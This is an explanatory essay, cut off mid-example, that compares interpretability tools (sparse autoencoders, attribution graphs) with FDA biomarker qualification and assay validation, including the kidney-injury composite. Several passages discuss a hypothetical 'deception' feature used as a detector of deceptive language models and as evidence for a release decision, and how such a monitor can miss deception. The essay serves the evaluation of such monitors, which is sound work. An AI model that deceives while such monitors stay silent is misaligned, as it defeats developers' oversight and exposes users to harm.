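# Context-of-use statements for interpretability tools, modeled on biomarker qualification

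## Background on biomarkers, sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Its tools turn the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each step into something a person can read, such as a named concept or a diagram of which concepts influenced an answer. A context-of-use statement for one of these tools would specify what its output is for and when people may rely on it. The idea comes from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a biological measurement as a tool for drug development only for one stated use, and the evidence it requires depends on that use.

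The evidence an interpretability finding needs depends on how the finding will be used. Suppose a researcher finds a component of a language model that becomes active when the model writes something it has reason to treat as false, and labels the component "deception". The finding is probably already good enough to justify an experiment, because the researcher would lose only some time if the label were wrong. Now suppose a company cites the same component's inactivity throughout testing as a reason to release the model. A wrong label could then expose many users to a deceptive model, so the company would want to know how often the component stays inactive while the model deceives, and whether that rate holds on prompts unlike the ones in the test.

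### Biomarkers and assays

A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process in the body, a disease process or a response to treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) excludes measures of how a person feels, functions or survives. Patients care about these outcomes, and a biomarker's value depends on its connection to them.

Blood pressure is an everyday example. The same group's chapter *Diagnostic Biomarker* (2016) lists it as a way to identify adults with essential hypertension, the common form of chronically high blood pressure. The entry covers only repeated readings taken outside the clinic in people aged 18 and over. A single reading can mislead because blood pressure changes with posture, exercise, hydration, medication and stress, and with whether the patient is at home or in a doctor's office.

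An assay is the procedure that measures a biomarker. For blood pressure, it consists of the inflatable cuff and the instructions for using it. An assay can be inaccurate even when the biomarker is useful, as when a cuff reads ten points too high, and an accurate assay may measure something with no bearing on disease. Analytical validation therefore tests whether the assay is accurate and repeatable enough for the intended use, while clinical validation tests the link between the biomarker and the outcome of interest. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Plan* (2019), an outline of what applicants should submit, treats the measurement platform as independent of the biomarker but still requires applicants to name at least one method of measuring it, to set a standard.

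Interpreting an assay's result also requires a rule, such as a cutoff above which a doctor diagnoses hypertension. The Working Group therefore uses the word "test" only for the materials, assay and interpretation criteria together.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation vector x for each token, a list of numbers that later layers use. The individual entries of x, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

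The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of the text than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. Three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each stands for one property. If only one property is present, its arrow can be read off exactly. If all three are present in equal amounts, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only when few properties are present at once.

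A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing, while leaving the language model itself unchanged. Its encoder takes the activation vector and computes

f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix with many more rows than x has entries, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one feature, and training pushes most entries to zero on any given token. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

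x̂ = Df(x) + c

Each column of D is a direction in the model's activation space, and the learned set of these directions is the sparse dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant c. The reconstruction error is x − x̂, the part of x that the reconstruction misses.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following quantity small over a large collection of activations:

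‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f(x)‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses. Increasing α reduces the number of features active at once, so a person has fewer to interpret, but it also makes the reconstruction less accurate.

If the three arrows are the rows of W and the columns of D, and b and c are zero, then an activation x equal to twice the first arrow gives Wx = (2, −1, −1). ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, leaving features (2, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. If x is instead the sum of the first two arrows, Wx = (½, ½, −1). The encoder picks out the right two features but at half their true strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as x, and the missing half is the reconstruction error.

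The sparsity penalty can bias activations, much as a laboratory instrument can bias measurements. Because the penalty depends on an activation's size as well as its presence, training can reduce it by shrinking every activation a little. Later designs try to avoid this. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the K largest activations, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each feature and penalize the number of active features.

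Features have no labels at first. To label one, a researcher usually collects the passages on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common; sometimes another language model drafts the label. The researcher can also look at which output tokens the feature makes more likely. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer a description that covers both what activates a component and what effects it has when active, and they treat every such description as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Shi and colleagues are more cautious and call the entries of f(x) "latents", because it is an open question whether they match the model's own features.

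In the medical comparison, the encoder corresponds to the assay because it turns a sample, the activation vector, into a number. That number, under its label ("activation of the deception feature"), corresponds to the biomarker, and what the model actually does corresponds to the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because a feature is defined only within the dictionary that contains it, whereas blood pressure exists whichever cuff measures it. A doctor who distrusts one cuff can try another, but a second dictionary gives a second reading of the same quantity only if someone has first shown that the two features match. This problem is usually less severe for biomarker developers.

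### Circuit tracing

A dictionary lists the features active at one place in the model. Circuit tracing is meant to show how those features produced an output. The version described here comes from *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Attribution graphs are built from the features of a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the input (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Its features therefore represent the computation the layer performs, while an autoencoder's features represent the activations at one point in the model.

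These layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information at one token position. They alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions. Both kinds add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

The first step in tracing a circuit is to replace the MLPs with a sparse stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained versions with between 300,000 and 30 million features. For the prompt under study, they freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others) and the divisors that rescale activations at the values the original model computed. They also add back, at each layer and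 token, whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These adjustments guarantee that the stand-in matches the original model's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two reach the output by the same route. They compare the stand-in to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Next comes the attribution graph, a map of influences for that one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes that hold the added corrections. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

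A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. In the simplest case, with no attention layer in the path, w measures how well the direction that s writes lines up with the direction that t reads. That part is fixed once training ends, whatever the prompt. The activation a(s) changes with every prompt, and so does any part of w that runs through attention, so a graph describes one computation and has to be drawn again for the next. Because of the freezing, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its total input, before the activation function is applied.

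One worked case is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, paths run from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG".

The raw attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, too many to interpret directly, so an algorithm prunes it to the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output. The researchers then group similar features by hand. For example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but the researchers combine them into one box in the diagram because all that matters here is that the word begins with D. This grouping takes judgment, and two analysts might group the features differently.

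The remaining graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the last step is to test it there. The researchers change a group of features, often by flipping the sign of each activation, put the altered contribution into the original model, and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. If the acronym graph is right, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken the features that promote a D and make "DAG" less likely.

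These tests also hold attention fixed, so they cannot reveal effects that come from redirecting it. For the same reason, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later worked on this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* by explaining attention patterns through features and adding them to the graphs.

### Claims, reference outcomes and safety cases

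"This feature represents deception" can mean several things, and they don't all need the same evidence. Shi and colleagues separate six.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry some information about the property |
| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder can read the property's value to a stated accuracy |
| Identification | The method has recovered the underlying direction itself |
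| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activations |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the effects of changes that played no part in fitting it |

Establishing one item in the table does not guarantee the items below it. For example, one can read a property accurately without having found the direction the model uses for it. A label based on a feature's most activating passages supports, at best, the items in the upper rows. An attribution graph is meant to support the items at the bottom, which is why interventions are so important for it.

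Checking any of these claims against behavior requires a reference outcome to compare with the tool's output. The reference outcome must be known independently of the tool. In medicine it is often a reference diagnosis. For a deception detector, it might be a set of transcripts from tasks set up so that the experimenters know whether the model deceived.

Sensitivity is the fraction of cases with the condition that a test flags. Specificity is the fraction of cases without the condition that it does not flag. The probability that a flagged case has the condition also depends on how common the condition is. A hypothetical detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, run on 100,000 responses of which 100 are deceptive, would flag 95 deceptive responses and 4,995 honest ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged responses would be deceptive.

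How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. The Working Group advises favoring high specificity when screening apparently healthy people for a rare disease, since false positives lead to needless treatment and worry. For patients at high risk of a disease that responds to early treatment, sensitivity may matter more. A deception detector that picks transcripts for a researcher to read can still be useful despite many false alarms, as long as the researcher has time to read the transcripts it flags.

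A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. If a developer argues that a model is safe to release because a detector found no deception, the most important errors are the deceptive responses the detector missed. The developer then needs a good estimate of the detector's sensitivity, based on reference outcomes that resemble the kind of deception the developer is worried about.

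## How the FDA qualifies a biomarker for one stated use

A drug company that relies on a biomarker in a trial is in a similar position to a developer that relies on a deception detector. Companies used to argue for their biomarkers one drug at a time, and the FDA weighed the evidence as it reviewed each drug. That evidence built up over years. The agency had no formal way to judge a biomarker's wider usefulness until it set up a qualification program in 2007.

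Congress gave the program a statutory basis in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 507 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "drug development tools", which include biomarkers. *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), the FDA's draft guidance on the evidence applicants need, gives the section's definitions of qualification and context of use. Qualification is a determination that, within the stated context of use, people can rely on the biomarker "to have a specific interpretation and application in drug development and regulatory review". The context of use is the set of circumstances in which they will use it for those purposes.

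Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, any company can use it for the stated use without submitting the supporting data again. This saves a lot of repeated work, but a mistake in one qualification can affect every drug program that relies on it. Qualification does not approve a test for use in ordinary medical care.

Applicants make three submissions, and the FDA must accept each before they make the next. The letter of intent proposes the biomarker and its context of use, the qualification plan describes how the applicants will gather the remaining evidence, and the full qualification package presents that evidence. The agency aims to review the letter within three months, the plan within six and the package within ten, according to *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Because FDA reviewers comment on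 the plan, applicants can learn which evidence is missing before they submit the full package.

### The parts of a context-of-use statement

A context-of-use statement has two components: the biomarker's category and its proposed use in drug development. The FDA recognizes seven categories. The FNIH Biomarkers Consortium's *Framework for Defining Evidentiary Criteria for Biomarker Qualification* (2016), a white paper that informed the draft guidance, defines them roughly as follows:

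- **Susceptibility/risk:** indicates the potential to develop a disease in someone who has no apparent disease.
- **Diagnostic:** identifies people who have a disease, or a subset of them.
- **Monitoring:** detects changes in a disease through repeated measurements.
- **Prognostic:** indicates how likely a clinical event, a recurrence or a worsening of the disease is.
- **Predictive:** identifies people who are more likely than others to benefit from a treatment or be harmed by it.
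- **Pharmacodynamic/response:** shows that the body has responded to a treatment.
- **Safety:** indicates the presence or extent of toxicity.

A biomarker's category determines what the applicants have to show. To show that a biomarker is prognostic, they can follow patients and see whether those with high levels get worse sooner. That result would not show that the biomarker is predictive, because patients with high levels might get worse sooner whichever treatment they receive. For that, the applicants would need to show that the treatment's effect differs between patients with high and low levels.

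The second component, the proposed use, includes the purpose, the stage of drug development, and the population or model system, which may be patients, healthy adults, rats or cultured cells. It also includes the drug's mechanism of action if that matters to how the biomarker works.

A recent example is glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), an enzyme measured in the blood. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) accepts GLDH as a safety biomarker for trial participants who may have a drug-induced liver injury and whose transaminases are high because of muscle injury or degeneration. Transaminases are enzymes routinely used to check for liver damage, but damaged muscle releases them too, so a high reading in these participants is weak evidence of liver damage. The FDA tells companies to use GLDH together with the standard liver tests and warns that nobody has studied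 GLDH in patients with pre-existing liver disease.

### Ten common deficiencies

The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Program Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists ten problems that its reviewers often see in these statements. The agency gives few reasons for its rules, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation of what each rule prevents.

| Deficiency | Error the rule helps prevent |
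|---|---|
| 1. The statement covers several patient populations or disease states | Assuming that evidence from one group holds for another |
| 2. The submission contains several contexts of use | Letting strong evidence for one use hide weak evidence for another |
| 3. The statement does not define the patient population | Leaving companies unable to tell whether their trial falls within the qualified use |
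| 4. The biomarker would guide clinical care rather than drug development | Treating qualification as permission to make decisions about ordinary patients |
| 5. The biomarker would only inform a company's internal decisions | Asking the FDA to vouch for a tool that no regulatory decision depends on |
| 6. The biomarker is an exploratory endpoint with no link to a regulatory decision | Asking whether evidence is sufficient before anyone has said what it must be sufficient for |
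| 7. The submission shows no benefit over qualified biomarkers or standard practice | Adding a test that tells researchers nothing they could not already learn |
| 8. The statement does not follow the required format, a category followed by a use or action | Describing a biomarker without saying what people will do with it |
| 9. The submission has no scientific rationale for the use | Relying on a correlation that may be a coincidence |
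| 10. The submission discusses many diseases without describing a specific one | Overlooking differences between diseases that affect what the biomarker means |

The fifth and sixth items exclude a lot of legitimate science. The FDA acknowledges that exploratory biomarkers may be valuable, and companies can still use them, but it won't qualify a biomarker unless the applicants can name a regulatory use for it.

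The same exclusion would cover an interpretability researcher who uses a "deception" label to choose the next experiment, which seems reasonable, since a mistake would mostly hurt the researcher. Excluding internal decisions fits interpretability less well. A company's internal decision to release a model can put the public at risk, so copying this rule literally could leave out some of the decisions for which good evidence matters most.

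### How the consequences of error set the evidence required

In the draft guidance, the FDA asks applicants to describe the drug development need, the context of use, and the potential benefits and risks. The answers determine how much evidence the agency expects.

Applicants describe the need for a new biomarker by explaining what existing tools cannot do and what the biomarker would add. For example, a safety biomarker may benefit trial participants by revealing toxicity earlier. A prognostic biomarker may benefit drug development in general by helping researchers recruit patients whose disease is likely to progress, which can make a smaller trial informative.

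The risks are the consequences of relying on the biomarker when it does not indicate what people think it does. A safety biomarker that misses early toxicity could expose participants to serious harm. If it raises a false alarm, a company might abandon a good drug, and future patients would lose the benefit.

Applicants also describe what would limit the damage from such errors. A company can use a new safety biomarker alongside its existing tests, so that it does not act on a single wrong reading alone. Researchers who use a prognostic biomarker to recruit patients can check partway through the trial whether the disease is progressing as fast as expected, and recruit more people if it isn't.

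The FDA expects stronger evidence if the benefits only slightly outweigh the risks, and tolerates more uncertainty if the benefits far outweigh the risks or applicants have an acceptable way to limit the harm. Suppose two companies want to use the same new kidney biomarker. One will add it to the standard tests and investigate if any of them looks abnormal, while the other will drop the standard tests and rely on the new biomarker alone. The second company needs much better evidence about how often the biomarker misses an injury, because no other test would catch the injuries it missed.

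Even for the first company, a second test adds little protection if both tests miss the same injuries. It can also make a trial more dangerous if researchers take a normal result as a reason to raise the dose.

The draft guidance contains no formula for this judgment. The FDA sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, and it also considers whether a biological explanation supports the correlation and whether separate studies agree. The FNIH Biomarkers Consortium describes a more exact rule that Williams and colleagues proposed in 2006, which requires the added benefit from a biomarker's true results to exceed the added cost of its false ones. The consortium considers the rule helpful for thinking about evidence but of limited practical use, because the cost includes harm to society, which is hard to measure. The FDA's approach is easier to apply to unfamiliar cases, but applicants are less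 certain what will satisfy the reviewers.

The FDA's 2018 framework is still a draft. In its December 2018 notice, the agency said it expected to issue a revised draft that would meet the Cures Act's requirement for guidance on biomarker standards. No revised or final version seems to have appeared, and an online index that includes guidance from January 2026 still lists the 2018 document as a draft. The draft does not bind the agency or applicants, so people who cite it as a model for interpretability are citing the FDA's published reasoning rather than settled law.

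### Analytical and clinical validation

Applicants for qualification need both analytical and clinical validation. For the FDA, analytical validation covers sample handling and the interpretation of results as well as the assay, so a laboratory with an excellent assay can still fail if it stores its samples badly.

Each kind of validation depends on the other. Researchers need a reliable test before they can choose a cutoff, because noisy readings blur the difference between healthy and injured people. They also need a cutoff before they can finish validating the test, because the cutoff determines how much error they can accept. For example, a test with errors of up to 20% would rarely misclassify people if the cutoff were a fivefold rise, but could easily do so if it were a 25% rise. The FDA advises applicants to improve the test and the cutoff in turn, then use a validated test to confirm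 the link to the clinical outcome.

For clinical validation, applicants show that the biomarker is related to how people feel, function or survive, preferably with data from several independent sources. The strongest evidence comes from a study that researchers designed for this purpose before collecting the data. The FDA also accepts data from studies with other aims, but it recommends that applicants write down their analysis plan before they look at the biomarker results. Otherwise they could try many biomarkers and cutoffs and report the combination that happened to work best.

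#### When the reference outcome is itself unreliable

The usual reference outcome for kidney injury is a rise in serum creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Blank and Thompson (2016) explain in *Clinical Review of PSTC/FNIH Kidney Safety Biomarker Qualification Submission* that creatinine reflects kidney function and is neither sensitive nor specific for injury.

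An unreliable reference can make a new biomarker look less accurate than it is. Suppose a drug injures the kidneys of ten volunteers and the new biomarker detects all ten injuries, but creatinine rises in only four. If researchers use creatinine as the reference, they will count six correct detections as false alarms.

The FDA advises applicants who lack a perfect reference to consider all the available data, including experimental models and the biological reasons for expecting the biomarker to work. In animal studies, for instance, researchers can see kidney damage directly by examining tissue under a microscope, but they then have to argue that the biomarker behaves similarly in humans. Interpretability researchers face much the same problem, since the deception they stage for a test may differ from the deception that worries them.

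### A worked example: six urine markers of kidney injury

Some drugs damage the kidney's tubules, the tiny tubes that turn filtered fluid into urine. Researchers especially want early detection of this damage in phase 1 trials, the first stage of testing in humans, because these trials often enroll healthy volunteers who have nothing to gain from the drug. Researchers can keep doses far below those that harmed animals, but such doses may be too low to be effective.

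In 2015 two groups jointly proposed combining six proteins measured in urine into one safety biomarker. They were the biomarkers consortium of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, and the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, which the nonprofit Critical Path Institute (C-Path) runs. The FDA qualified their biomarker in 2018. The FDA's *Biomarker Qualification Determination*, its letter to the applicants, contains the official context of use, which divides into these parts:

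| Part | The FDA's wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "A safety composite biomarker panel" | Using it to show that a drug works |
| Relation to other tests | "to be used in conjunction with traditional measures" | Replacing creatinine or other standard tests |
| Purpose | "to aid in the detection of kidney tubular injury" | Diagnosing an injury from the composite alone |
| Stage and population | "in phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers" | Trials in patients |
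| Condition | "when there is an a priori concern" that the drug may injure the tubules in humans | Routine use with every new drug |

The FDA's *Qualification Decision and Executive Summary* explains how to calculate the composite. Researchers measure the six proteins before and after the volunteer takes the drug. They divide each concentration by the concentration of creatinine in the same urine sample, which corrects for how dilute the urine is. They then calculate the fold change (FC) for each protein, its later value divided by its starting value. The composite measure (CM) for one volunteer is the geometric mean of the six fold changes:

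CM = (FC₁ × FC₂ × FC₃ × FC₄ × FC₅ × FC₆)^(1/6)

The group's score is the geometric mean of its members' composites. Researchers compare this score with a threshold that depends on the group's size and the false alarm rate they are willing to accept.

Combining the proteins can hide a large change in one or two of them. If one protein triples, another doubles and the other four stay the same, the composite is the sixth root of 6, or about 1.35. That is below 1.38, one of the thresholds the applicants tested. The FDA therefore advises researchers to investigate a very high reading for any one protein or volunteer, even if the group's score looks normal.

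#### What the data showed

The thresholds come from 76 healthy volunteers at a single site, who took no drug and gave samples about three weeks apart. Their results therefore show how much the composite varies in healthy people. When the applicants repeatedly drew random groups from these data, the score exceeded 1.38 about 1% of the time, as they had intended.

The applicants tested the composite in people exposed to a harmful drug, using data from 39 patients with mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs. Four had surgery without cisplatin, a cancer drug that can damage the kidneys. The other 35 received cisplatin, and 13 of them had a rise in serum creatinine, a sign of kidney injury.

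Scores for the cisplatin patients exceeded the threshold more than 99% of the time, but the FDA's statistical reviewer found no substantial difference in scores between patients with a creatinine rise and those without one. The composite may have been detecting injuries that creatinine missed. It may also have been responding to cancer or surgery, and the reviewers noted that the patients' results fell outside the healthy range even at baseline. Blank and Thompson concluded that the data "neither support nor refute the value" of the composite in healthy volunteers.

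The evidence had other gaps. Nobody had tested the thresholds on a second dataset, and the applicants had not planned the composite when they designed the study of healthy volunteers. The best time to collect urine after a dose was unknown, so a badly timed sample might miss an injury. Infections and some cancers can raise individual proteins, and blood in the urine interferes with some of the assays. Most importantly, nobody knew the composite's sensitivity or specificity for drug-induced kidney injury.

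#### Why the FDA qualified it anyway

The FDA accepted this evidence because the proposed use did not require strong evidence. Animal studies and published research suggested that the individual proteins respond to kidney injury, and the composite might help researchers make decisions about drugs they already suspected of causing it. Volunteers would still receive the standard tests, so the agency considered the added risk minimal. It also expected the narrow context of use to reduce the chance of a wrong conclusion. The FDA did not qualify the composite for monitoring the safety of individual patients.

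The reviewers narrowed the claim as well as the setting. The applicants had asked the FDA to accept the composite as a biomarker of "kidney tubular injury response". Blank and Thompson preferred to say only that a group's results differed from those expected in healthy volunteers, and that this difference should prompt further investigation. The data from the 76 volunteers support that claim fairly well. The official statement describes the composite as an aid to detecting injury, which goes a little further than the human data. Support for that wording comes mainly from research on animals and on the individual proteins.

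The difference matters when the result is normal. A high score leads to more tests, which can show that it was a false alarm. A normal score may reassure researchers, but how much it should depends on the composite's sensitivity, which is unknown. C-Path (2026) reports that companies are using the six proteins to help choose doses and decide whether to continue with a drug, and that the results can add confidence that a drug is not injuring the kidneys. C-Path helped develop the biomarker and so has an interest in presenting it favorably, but its account suggests that companies value the test partly for its normal results, for which the 2018 evidence was weakest.

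### Starting narrow and widening the use

The FDA encourages applicants who lack the data for an ambitious use to begin with a limited one. Companies can then use the biomarker in trials, and the results may support a wider use later. In the draft guidance, the agency gives the example of a biomarker that first helps researchers choose a dose and eventually serves as a trial endpoint, the measure for judging whether a drug works. Each new use requires its own determination. A formal system of tiers would require a change in the law, according to a white paper quoted in Pink Sheet's *Tiered, Risk-Based Approach Could Increase US FDA Biomarker Qualification Utility*.

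In the *BQRT Review of PSTC Nephrotoxicity Biomarkers*, FDA reviewers accepted seven urinary markers for detecting sudden drug-induced kidney damage in rats. Three of these markers later became part of the human composite. The reviewers considered any broader use uncertain because the data covered a limited number of compounds, animals and independent studies.

After the 2018 decision, C-Path asked for a wider human use that would let researchers interpret the markers in individual participants, including those who had normal kidney function but were not healthy volunteers. The FDA accepted the plan in its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Plan Determination Letter* (2024), but made many requests for changes and further evidence.

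In one request, the FDA recommended replacing the phrase "normal renal function", which companies applying the statement could interpret differently, with two measurements. Participants would need a glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter blood, of at least 60 mL/min/1.73 m², and a urinary albumin-to-creatinine ratio below 30 mg/g.

The move from groups to individuals also changed how much measurement error the FDA could accept. Suppose blood in one volunteer's urine doubles the reading for one protein. That volunteer's composite score, which averages six proteins, would rise by only 12%, and the score for a group of six volunteers would rise by about 2%. Averaging greatly reduces the effect of isolated errors, but it gives much less protection when the same error affects everyone. An assay that was good enough for the 2018 use could therefore be inadequate for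 the new one.

The FDA therefore asked C-Path to show that the assays were good enough for decisions about individual participants. It wanted C-Path to analyze how errors from storage, interference and ordinary variation might add up and push a participant's result across a threshold. C-Path had tested only two drugs for interference with the assays, and participants might have been taking others. It had also stored samples for up to 46 months before measuring clusterin, one of the six proteins, although its own tests had found clusterin stable for only three months. The FDA asked it to justify using those samples.

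C-Path's *BmDR Newsletter September 2025* (2025) reports that the applicants have submitted a qualification package for the wider use. Companies have supplied less data than the strategy of starting narrow requires. In May 2026, the FDA (2026) asked companies and academic researchers to share results for the same six proteins because it still wanted to learn how much the proteins vary within and between people, how quickly they change after an injury, and whether they predict injury better than the standard tests do. Companies often regard such data as exploratory and do not consistently send them to the agency, so using a qualified biomarker does not automatically produce the evidence needed to widen its use.

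## How the validation of a laboratory assay is scaled to its use

The kidney markers needed more precise assays for judging one participant than for comparing groups. Laboratory scientists face the same problem with every new biomarker, and they usually address it with fit-for-purpose validation, in which the decision that the data will support determines how much and what kind of validation an assay needs. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Sifting for gold dust in a mine of coal*, the phrase first appeared alongside the word "biomarker" in a 2006 paper by Lee and colleagues, which seems to have grown out of an October 2003 workshop.

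### Why the rules for measuring drugs did not suit biomarkers

Drug companies already had rules for measuring drugs in blood. To check a drug assay, a laboratory can take plasma from someone who has never taken the drug, add a known amount of the pure drug, and see whether the assay returns that amount. *Fit-for-purpose biomarker method validation for application in clinical trials of anticancer drugs* (Cummings, Raynaud and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual limits. Repeat readings should vary by less than 15%, or 20% at the lowest concentration the assay can reliably measure. When the laboratory later measures patients' samples, it includes control samples of known concentration in each batch. It accepts the batch if at least four of six controls read within 15% of their true values.

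Biomarker laboratories often can't follow this procedure. The body makes most biomarkers itself, so it is hard to find blood that contains none of the one being measured. The purified protein a laboratory buys as a reference may also differ from the protein in patients, which may be folded differently, bound to another molecule or partly broken down. An assay can therefore measure the purified protein perfectly and still give wrong results for patients' samples. Laboratories also may not know what concentrations to expect in people with the disease.

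The drug rules also set the same limits regardless of how the data would be used. Cummings and colleagues quote the International Organisation for Standardisation, which defines validation as evidence that a method meets the requirements of "a specific intended use". They conclude that comparing an assay with preset limits is not, strictly speaking, enough to validate it. The comparison can still show that the assay is working properly.

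### The validation cycle

Fit-for-purpose validation begins with pre-validation, in which the laboratory and the people who want the data agree on what the data are for and how much error they can accept, then choose an assay and write a validation plan. Cummings and colleagues write that defining the purpose is perhaps the most critical stage.

The next stage of validation depends on the assay's purpose. Exploratory validation is a fairly light set of tests for studies that look for large effects and in which a mistake would have little effect on the final product, such as a screen of candidate drugs. Advanced validation involves more tests and documentation, and suits studies that monitor a drug's safety, distinguish the effects of similar doses, or support an application for approval.

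In-study validation happens while the laboratory measures samples from a real trial. It can reveal problems that prepared samples would not, such as a clinic leaving blood at room temperature too long. The laboratory may also remeasure some patients' samples to see whether the results agree. Cummings and colleagues prefer this check to relying on control samples alone, because controls often differ in composition from patients' samples.

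These stages form a cycle because the purpose can change. Suppose an exploratory trial suggests that patients with high levels of a protein respond better to a drug, and the company now wants to use the protein to select patients. The laboratory has to return to pre-validation and reconsider how much error it can accept. Its earlier results may still be useful, but they were obtained for a less demanding purpose.

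### Which properties a laboratory can test

The type of assay limits what a laboratory can validate. Cummings and colleagues use a classification with these main types:

- **Definitive quantitative:** the laboratory has a well-characterized reference that represents the biomarker in patients, so it can calculate an absolute concentration. Mass spectrometry can work this way.
- **Relative quantitative:** the laboratory has a reference, but it does not fully represent the biomarker in patients. Most assays that use antibodies to measure proteins are of this type.
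- **Quasi-quantitative:** the assay produces a number on a continuous scale, but the laboratory has no reference of known concentration. Quantitative RT-PCR, which measures RNA, is an example.
- **Qualitative:** the result is a category, such as the presence or absence of a gene product, or a grade for how strongly a tissue sample stains.

Accuracy is how close a reading is to the true value. It depends on both bias, which pushes readings in one direction, and random error. Precision is how closely repeated readings agree. Analytical sensitivity usually means the lowest level an assay can reliably distinguish from background, and analytical specificity is its ability to measure the biomarker without interference from other substances. These two analytical measures differ from the diagnostic sensitivity and specificity of a deception detector.

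The table gives the properties that Cummings and colleagues recommend testing.

| Property | Definitive quantitative | Relative quantitative | Quasi-quantitative | Qualitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specificity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dilution behavior | Yes | Yes | No | No |
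| Stability of samples and reagents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Laboratories can check whether a patient's sample responds like the reference by diluting the sample. If they dilute it to half and then a quarter of its strength, the readings should fall in proportion, say from 800 to 400 to 200. Multiplying each reading by its dilution factor then gives 800 every time. If the readings are 800, 600 and 400 instead, the corrected values are 800, 1,200 and 1,600, and something in the sample is probably interfering with the assay. The usual test, called parallelism, requires the corrected values to have a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) below 30%. The coefficient for these values is 33%, so the assay fails.

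The other limits for biomarkers are also looser than those for drugs. The default for precision and accuracy is 25%, or 30% at the lowest measurable concentration. For antibody-based assays, the recommended limit on bias and on variation between runs is 20%, or 25% at either end of the measurable range. Laboratories can depart from these figures if they have a scientific reason.

Cummings and colleagues are skeptical of the four-out-of-six rule, even with a looser limit. If two of the six controls can fall outside the limit, a third of the patients' readings might too, and the laboratory would not know which ones. They prefer methods that combine bias and random error into a total error. One of these, the accuracy profile, uses repeated measurements on several days to predict a range that will contain, for example, 95% of future readings. The laboratory can then compare that range with the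 error its users can accept.

The activation of a sparse dictionary feature most resembles a quasi-quantitative result. It is a number on a continuous scale, but researchers have no sample containing a known amount of "deception" to calibrate it against. They can test whether the feature responds consistently and what else activates it, but not whether an activation of 4 is accurate.

Cummings and colleagues faced this problem with an assay for nucleosomes, fragments of DNA and protein that dying cells release. The manufacturer supplied a positive control but no calibration standard, and the control came in a buffer unlike blood. They therefore concentrated on patients' samples, remeasuring up to six of them to check that the results were reproducible. They argue that the fewer properties a laboratory can test in advance, the sooner it needs to try the assay on clinical samples.

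### One assay and two uses

An example shows how the required precision depends on the use. Suppose a laboratory uses an antibody-based assay to measure a protein that averages 100 units in patients with some disease. Readings of the same sample across many runs have a standard deviation of 20 units. This 20% error is within the 25% default. For simplicity, assume the error is equally large at every concentration.

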